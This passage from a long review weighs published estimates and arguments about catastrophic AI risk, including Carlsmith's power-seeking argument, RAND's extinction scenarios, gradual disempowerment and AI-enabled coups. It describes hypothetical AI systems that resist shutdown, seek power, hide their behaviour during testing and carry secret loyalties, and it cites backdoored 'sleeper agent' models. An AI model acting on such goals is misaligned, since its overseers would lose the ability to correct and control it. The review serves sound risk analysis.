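A newer study appears to find far greater danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The researchers were from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to whoever is most famous. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

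The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to 2030. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this twice, assuming first that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and then that they take "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of answers ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for opaque AI systems.

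If current practices continue, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Precautions lowered the probabilities considerably, though none fell below 5 per cent. These are five of the risks:

| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, current practices | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
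| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |

An outcome counted as "catastrophic" here if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as privacy and democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so a single storm would reach the top of this scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic's clear case of a global catastrophe involves a hundred times the $100 billion threshold in losses, and the tournament's definition requires 800 times as many deaths. Someone who expects AI-assisted fraud and hacking to cost the world $100 billion could therefore put the probability of catastrophe very high without expecting any deaths.

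This explains some otherwise odd results. False information had a 12.8 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and environmental harm, such as the energy use of data centres, still had a 12 per cent chance with precautions. Neither seems likely to kill 800 million people by 2030. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that the experts may have concentrated on money because it is easier to estimate than harm to democracy.

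The University of Queensland (2026) announced that the experts saw at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. Readers who take "catastrophic" to mean something like a world war will misunderstand this. Combining the estimates for the 18 risks would be even more misleading. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the risks are probably correlated and nobody on the panel estimated the total. Some of the risks also overlap, so a single catastrophe could be counted twice.

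The Delphi study is more useful for comparing AI risks with each other than for judging the size of any of them. The experts expected precautions to help most with dangerous capabilities, weapons, competition and conflicting goals, but these risks started from high levels and so had more room to fall. The study didn't specify any precautions, so each expert may have had different ones in mind.

### Yearly probabilities

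The tournament's main forecasts cover 78 years, from 2023 to 2100, and the Delphi study covers five. A common way to allow for this is to convert both into yearly probabilities. If the chance of a catastrophe over *n* years is *P* and the risk is the same every year, then:

Yearly probability = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

The tournament's AI experts forecast a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe over 78 years. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance of avoiding one is the 78th root of 0.88, or about 0.99836, so the yearly risk is about 0.16 per cent.

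| Estimate for AI | Event | Years | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, experts | 10% of people die | 78 | 12% | 0.16% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 10% of people die | 78 | 2.1% | 0.028% |
| Tournament, experts | Extinction | 78 | 3% | 0.039% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 78 | 0.38% | 0.0049% |
| Delphi, highest-rated risk | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 5 | 21.5% | 4.7% |
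| Delphi, a risk rated at 10% | The same | 5 | 10% | 2.1% |

The yearly figure for the Delphi study's highest-rated risk is 29 times the figure for the tournament's experts. The conversion corrects only for the number of years. The two figures still refer to different events, so the ratio does not measure how much experts' concern changed between 2022 and 2025.

The assumption of a constant risk also conflicts with the forecasts. At 0.16 per cent a year, the chance of an AI catastrophe between 2023 and 2030 would be about 1.3 per cent. The tournament's experts put it at 0.35 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.01 per cent, so both groups expected most of the danger to come later. The gap between the two studies is therefore even wider for the period they share than the table suggests. The lower threshold probably accounts for much of the gap. The Delphi study's later date may also matter,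 since the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The choice of average may matter too, because the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the tournament reports medians.

### Toby Ord's estimates and the AI Impacts surveys

Before the tournament, writers on existential risk most often quoted the table in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that each of these dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

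| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes, including others not shown | 1 in 6 |

Ord meant these estimates as rough indications that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. For AI, he started from surveys in which researchers gave about an even chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate then implies about a 1 in 5 chance that such machines, if built, would take control of humanity's future. That 1 in 5 figure is mostly his own judgement.

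Ord's 10 per cent isn't directly comparable with the tournament experts' 3 per cent for extinction, because an existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone. Ord also thought engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war more than seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. People who have thought hard about all these dangers disagree about how to rank them as well as how likely they are, and they disagree about pathogens and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

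In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. Respondents assigned probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 per cent, and the mean was 9 per cent. Most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but many of them still gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

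These researchers were surveyed because they had published on AI, whether or not they worked on its dangers, so the survey is some evidence against the idea that only a small circle of specialists takes extinction seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the true probability, because AI researchers have no particular training in forecasting extinction. The survey question also sets no date and assumes that the machines will exist, so the 5 per cent cannot be compared directly with the tournament's 3 per cent.

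### Who answers, and how researchers put the question

Each of these groups is unrepresentative. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The Delphi panel included people who had nominated themselves, and each of them rated the risks closest to their own work. About 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply. People who find the subject absurd may be less willing to spend hours on it, which would push the estimates up. But specialists may also be worried because they know more, and in that case excluding them would make the sample worse.

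Question wording can matter just as much. When AI Impacts asked some of its respondents for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent among others, who were asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Some of the difference may be chance, since different people answered, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording also changed the forecast of when machines would overtake people. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116.

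The instability is worst at low probabilities. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, some people gave the chance of extinction as a percentage, while others saw examples of rare events and gave it as odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the answers given as odds were about a million times lower. People asked for a percentage will naturally choose a number like 1 or 5, since 0.00001 seems an eccentric answer. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that tournament participants would be less susceptible because they were used to probabilities or had settled views. This is plausible, but one reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

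The participants' forecasts of AI extinction varied enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, converted them into yearly probabilities. It excluded seven people who had put the risk at exactly zero. Among the rest, the forecast at the 95th percentile was 0.59 per cent a year, almost 500,000 times the forecast at the 5th percentile. A median hides this spread. The narrow error bars sometimes reported with such medians show how precisely researchers know the group's middle opinion, not how well the group can predict the future.

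Nobody can check these forecasts the way weather forecasters check theirs, by seeing whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 per cent, one would need about 250 similar cases to expect even one such event, and human extinction can happen only once. The estimates show that many informed people, including some with good records on shorter-term questions, do not consider the danger negligible, but they cannot establish whether the true figure is nearer to 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

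### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Uncertain estimates could still do harm if they drew attention away from existing problems, a concern some critics had about the 2023 Statement on AI Risk.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm now, or as beneficial, and then rated their concern about various AI risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. In every condition, respondents were more concerned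 about the immediate harms than about the distant ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others. But the experiments measured what people felt just after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also provide little evidence about institutions. A legislature has a limited number of days for AI bills, and a foundation that pays for research on extinction can't spend the same money on bias. Answering critics who object to where governments and funders direct their effort would require evidence from budgets and legislation.

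## Theoretical arguments about loss of control and seizure of power

Forecasters who assign a high risk to an AI catastrophe rely mostly on arguments about how one could happen. The best-known argument is that people could lose control of AI systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in using "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

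According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the international report found that today's systems are not capable of taking control from humans. They would have to become much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI agents have already acted without authorization on a small scale, but the theoretical arguments are about more capable systems that developers may build later.

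### The argument from instrumental goals

The case for expecting loss of control has five premises:

1. Developers will build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Resources, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal, so these systems will tend to seek them.
4. People will fail to notice or correct this in time.
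5. The systems will then do harm on a global scale.

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as people pursue money to buy food. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so preventing this serves its goal. Money, computing power and influence over people would likewise help a system whether its goal was to cure a disease or to run a fraud.

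*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that AI could differ from other dangerous technologies because a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to work against people trying to stop it, since their success would interfere with its plans. Radioactive contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, there is a 1 in 10 chance that being switched off comes top. For nine goals out of ten, then, staying on is the better choice. With *n* outcomes open to an agent that stays on:

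Share of goals for which staying on is best = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems can contribute to the case for existential risk. The simplified version is limited because it draws goals at random, whereas developers train systems towards particular goals and can favour systems that accept being switched off. It also assumes that the agent always finds the best choice. Preferring to stay on does not imply trying to take over the world, since a system might get the most resources by doing its job well and asking for a larger budget.

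Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic about AI extinction, made a different objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans evolved this drive as social animals competing for status, whereas machines have no such history and engineers have no need to build the drive in.

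Russell's coffee robot is meant to show that a machine could resist being switched off without any drive to dominate. LeCun replies that sensible engineers would build safeguards into the robot's goal and correct it if it misbehaved. That would be a good answer if engineers wrote a system's goals directly, but Carlsmith worries that with current methods they don't. They search for a system that does well on some measure of its behaviour, and they neither control nor fully understand the objectives it ends up with.

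An AI system could achieve its target in a way nobody wanted. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) gives the example of a system that tries to improve maternal health by forcibly sterilising women, since people who can't become pregnant can't die in childbirth. A very capable system would presumably know that its developers didn't intend this, but researchers disagree about whether training can make it act on that knowledge.

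Testing would normally reveal such a fault, but a system that can distinguish training from use could behave well during testing and give its developers no sign that anything was wrong. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the existence of such systems among the preconditions for disaster.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation. To estimate how likely the whole argument was to be right, he split it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

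The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans based on a model of the world, and the model is accurate enough to predict what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
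| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
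| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5 per cent. He gave reasons for doubt at each stage. Developers might have little incentive to build planning systems if collections of specialised tools could do the same work. Controlling such systems might be fairly easy if developers trained them firmly against any power-seeking they could observe. Even after $1 trillion of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, humanity would still be far from losing all its power.

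Multiplication makes it easy to see how the result depends on each judgement, since halving any one probability halves the total.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Such systems are almost certainly possible (95% instead of 65%) | 7.5% |
| Safe systems are very likely to be much harder to build (80% instead of 40%) | 10.3% |
| A trillion-dollar disaster is unlikely to grow into total loss of power (10% instead of 40%) | 1.3% |
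| The first five probabilities are each 10 points higher | 12.0% |
| The first five probabilities are each 10 points lower | 1.8% |

A difference of ten percentage points is small for guesses of this kind, but applied to five premises it produces estimates almost seven times apart. The table also shows that someone whom rapid progress in AI made certain that these systems were possible would, on that basis alone, raise the estimate only to 7.9 per cent. They would reach a much higher estimate only if they also changed their mind about how hard the systems are to control or how well people would respond, perhaps because fast progress leaves less time to solve the control problem and to respond.

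In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He has never claimed that the estimate is very precise, and he gave two general reasons to distrust it. First, the argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Second, most of the people he discussed the subject with were colleagues and friends who already worried about it.

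### Whether long chains of premises mislead

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought his method made the risk look too small. People hesitate to call anything certain, so each additional premise tends to lower the final probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 per cent will give a ten-step argument at most about 35 per cent and a twenty-step argument at most about 12 per cent, even if every step is certain.

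Forecasters may also find it hard to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. To judge whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a total loss of human power, they have to imagine a world in which companies have already released dangerous systems and ignored the early warnings. If they picture today's world instead, they will probably be too optimistic about the response. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, for example if a system without all three properties seized power. Carlsmith acknowledged this and would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for it.

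*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Carlsmith listed what would have to go wrong, when one could equally list what would have to go right before the danger was over. Suppose that safety requires a reliable way to control systems' goals, its adoption by every leading developer, protection against theft, and methods that keep working as systems improve. If each has an 80 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, which leaves a 59 per cent chance of failure. These numbers are only illustrative, but a person who gives moderate probabilities to everything can reach 5 per cent or 59 per cent depending on which outcome they break into steps.

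In a discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that refusing to divide a claim into parts has its own danger, because a single overall guess can hide how many things would have to happen. He also reworked his argument with fewer premises, and in a form where readers estimate the chance of avoiding disaster. Estimating the chances of both disaster and no disaster is a sensible check, because if the two don't add up to 100 per cent, the estimates are unstable.

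Another commenter in the same discussion complained that a 5 per cent risk means being 95 per cent confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". That level of confidence seems bold only if one starts from an even chance. For most specific predictions about the next half-century, being 95 per cent confident that they will fail is ordinary caution. The complaint needs an argument that disaster is the default outcome, which is the point in dispute.

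### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that default in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but they think people can keep control of it by familiar means and that its effects will take decades to spread through the economy.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The first stage can move quickly while the last remains slow. Factory owners, for example, needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further. On this view, people would have time to find faults while AI systems still had limited responsibilities.

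Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Writers who fear superintelligence often point out that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith himself thought this comparison "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but do not control what happens to mice, and humans can influence how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over human evolution. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, attributing human power mainly to technology. People would also gain power by using AI tools, so an AI system would face humans equipped with those tools rather than unaided humans.

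A company can also control a system by restricting what it may do, monitoring it, requiring a person's approval for risky actions and installing automatic cut-offs, so control does not depend entirely on giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at smaller tasks first, so nobody would trust it to run a power station.

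The usual reply is that competition can lead people to trust AI systems too early. Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake under commercial pressure, and a company with a faster but less reliable AI system might take similar risks. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that such risks call for regulation, as they did with cars. Their argument is weaker against a system that behaves well in order to gain trust, because a good record on small tasks would then be poor evidence about large ones. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. Carlsmith was unsure how common it would be, because only a system with long-term goals would have a reason to wait until it was trusted.

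Slow adoption is also less reassuring if the dangerous systems are used only inside the companies that make them. A developer can use its best model to help build the next one without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. Carlsmith considered such rapid improvement one of the main ways correction could fail. He agreed that in slower scenarios, accidents would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He noted that countries have cut back nuclear power after accidents and avoided human cloning.

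LeCun expects more time for a different reason. He argues that language models of the current type will not reach human-level intelligence, which would require systems that learn how the physical world works. If he is right, the systems in Carlsmith's first premise might take longer to arrive. But he expects researchers to build human-level machines eventually by other methods, so his argument mostly postpones the question of whether people could control them.

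The two sides can accept the same premises and still arrive at very different estimates of the risk. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might lower the chance that safe systems are much harder to build to 10 per cent, and the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster grows into total loss of power to 5 per cent. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the risk by 2070 would be 0.16 per cent, or about 1 in 600. A pessimist who gave the six premises 95, 95, 80, 90, 80 and 95 per cent would get 49 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would not endorse either number, since they consider such probabilities too unreliable to guide policy.

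### How AI could cause human extinction

Even a system that sought power might not get it. Carlsmith listed obstacles such as the cost of computing power, security that improves along with hacking, and the difficulty of hiding factories and laboratories. A system that could control robots or pay people to work for it would have more options than one limited to sending messages.

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what a hostile AI system would have to do to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this.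 They considered only whether an AI system could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

| Scenario | What it would take | RAND's judgement on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Getting nuclear weapons launched, then killing the survivors | No plausible way for AI to overcome the obstacles |
| Pathogens | Making and spreading diseases that kill nearly everyone, then reaching isolated communities | Possible; likelihood unknown |
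| Geoengineering | Secretly making enough powerful greenhouse gas to leave nowhere habitable | A true threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

RAND's researchers considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in decisions about using nuclear weapons, an AI system might deceive the people making those decisions, or it might take over the weapons' control systems. They judged that none of these would cause human extinction, even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, because the explosions would put less ash into the atmosphere than the impact that killed the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The result would still be one of the worst disasters in history, as the research on nuclear famine shows.

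Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. But Vermeer thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100 per cent, and that an AI system could spread them quickly around the world. Reaching people who had isolated themselves would be harder. The system would need robots or human helpers, and its power supply would be failing because the people who maintained it were dying.

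The geoengineering scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the planet uninhabitable. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's statement that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this.

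Secrecy seems the least plausible part of that scenario. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that air measurements had shown an unexpected rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned industrial gas. A stockpile of several hundred million tonnes would be thousands of times larger. Even small leaks might reveal it, as would the raw materials and factories it required.

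In all three scenarios, RAND's researchers concluded, an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer concluded that AI could not cause extinction by accident, though he thought developers might build a system with all four abilities without meaning to. He opposed halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommended measures that would help in any case, including fewer nuclear weapons, controls on powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

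The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, argued in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that a system could take control without killing many people and then cause extinction later, at any pace. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million inhabitants.

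RAND's scenarios largely leave out the important distinction between winning control and killing everyone. But the Rotterdam comparison understates what winning control requires. Germany already had an army in the country and could credibly threaten to bomb other cities. An AI system would need some equivalent means of enforcing its demands. The Observatory also objected that RAND's researchers had tried to guess the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. This is true, but if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, neither a failure to find a workable plan nor the bare assertion that it would find one is strong evidence about the danger.

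A system's need for maintainers also gives people a way to fight back. According to Gruetzemacher, an uncontrolled system would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity to operate worldwide. Cutting these off could stop it, but people depend on most of them too. A prolonged power cut would interrupt food supplies and medical care, and dormant copies of the system on other devices might restart when the power returned. He therefore recommends reserves and backup systems that would let a government order a shutdown without causing a second disaster.

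### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system planning against them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are abrupt, from accumulative ones, in which lesser harms weaken society until it can't withstand a shock. The harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights, as summarised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). For example, years of forged videos might teach people to distrust official announcements. A cyberattack that stopped bank payments for a week could then cause a panic that a more trusting society would have avoided.

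*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains in more detail how such a decline could become permanent. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Workers can strike, consumers can stop buying and soldiers can refuse to fight. Even a brutal government needs its people alive and productive. If AI did most of the work, that protection would disappear.

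In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it might do nearly all mental work better than people, including the work in any newly created jobs. A company that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to make worthless, which would speed up the shift to AI.

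The process could look like prosperity for a long time. Suppose workers receive 60 units of a 100-unit economy, which then grows to 1,000 units while their share falls to 10 per cent. Workers now receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before, but their share of the economy is a sixth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute disempowerment* if people can no longer meet their basic needs. If demand from AI companies also raised the prices of land and energy tenfold, workers could buy only a sixth as much of either as before, despite their higher income.

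Critch and Tsimerman take this to its conclusion in a story where nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights, become most of the world's consumers and voters, and make it more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food, so most of humanity starves. The story depends on humanoid robots becoming common from 2027 and taking over the workforce in 2030, which leaves almost no time for the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

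Governments could in theory prevent this by taxing AI profits and sharing them out, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic and political systems influence each other. Rich AI companies would lobby against the tax, and a state funded by AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needed. Giving each AI system the right goals would not be enough either, since competition between owners could push everyone else aside even if each system served its owner perfectly. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

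Jedlička's main criticism is that people in these scenarios hardly react. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as people using wealth to buy political influence, but not feedback that would slow the decline, such as strikes, protest parties or bans. People have often resisted technologies, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI alone could similarly cause a political upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives.

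This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment will proceed smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. That is most convincing for a single firm or country facing many competitors, and much less so for a large bloc that could ban imports made without human workers. Resistance also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the upheaval Jedlička describes could lead to sensible laws or to a very destructive conflict.

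The hardest part of the argument to establish is that people would lose power permanently. People have often lost political power and won it back, usually because their rulers still needed them to work, fight or pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI would make the loss irreversible therefore depends on machines replacing nearly all human labour, including the physical work of maintaining the machines. If people still did a tenth of the essential work, they could threaten to strike.

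### Seizure of power by people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a small group could deliberately exploit the same loss of bargaining power to seize control. Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need those people to cooperate.

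Suppose a coup needs 20 key people, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If obedient AI systems replaced 18 of them, the chance would be 0.8², or 64 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since officers tend to join whichever side they expect to win. That makes coups easier than the 1 per cent figure suggests, but it also means that a few early refusals can stop one, and obedient AI systems would not refuse.

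Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Developers could openly build systems that obey one leader, such as a head of state who has military robots built to be loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone but helped one person at a decisive moment. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into an opponent's networks.

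Researchers have built simple versions of the mechanism behind secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. A model with one trained trigger is still far from a system that could recognise a good moment for a coup and carry it out unnoticed.

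Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about slow adoption applies here too. Armies take years to buy and test equipment, and they would need to hand over much of their authority to AI systems before a leader could do without soldiers. People would also continue to repair drones, run power stations and deliver fuel for some time. But a coup requires control of fewer things than human extinction does. Replacing the units that guard a capital might be enough, and a government that feared a foreign rival could automate those early.

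Making AI more obedient would lower the risk of loss of control but help a would-be dictator, whose systems might otherwise turn against him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose that AI systems should refuse to help with coups, that outside experts should inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that no one person should control the most capable ones. A system that refuses illegal orders is harder to misuse, but designers would have to make sure it could not use the same discretion to refuse a lawful order to shut down.

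An AI-assisted coup in one country would become a global catastrophe if the new ruler used the same systems to dominate other states or started a major war. It could be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if the regime spread across the world and lasted indefinitely. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, lost a war or lost the support of the people he relied on. Of these limits, AI would most directly weaken the ruler's dependence on supporters. Rival states with their own AI could still resist, unless one side had gained a very large lead.

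## Trials of AI help with biological weapons

Almost every list of AI dangers includes biological weapons, mainly because people infected in an attack could pass a contagious disease to others without any further effort by the attacker. A small group could therefore cause a global catastrophe without an army or a large budget. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a lack of expertise is a major reason past attempts to make such weapons failed. If AI supplied that expertise, more people might succeed.

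An attacker would have to plan the attack, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguished between two types of AI that might help. Language models such as ChatGPT could bring existing knowledge to more people. Biological design tools, which are specialised models, could help experts make something more dangerous. The paper described these risks as largely speculative and called for studies of uplift, meaning how much more people can do with AI than with the internet alone. Eighteen months later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) still found no evidence that the chatbots of the time meaningfully increased the risk.

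### A trial with 153 novices

The largest study of uplift in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly divided them into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

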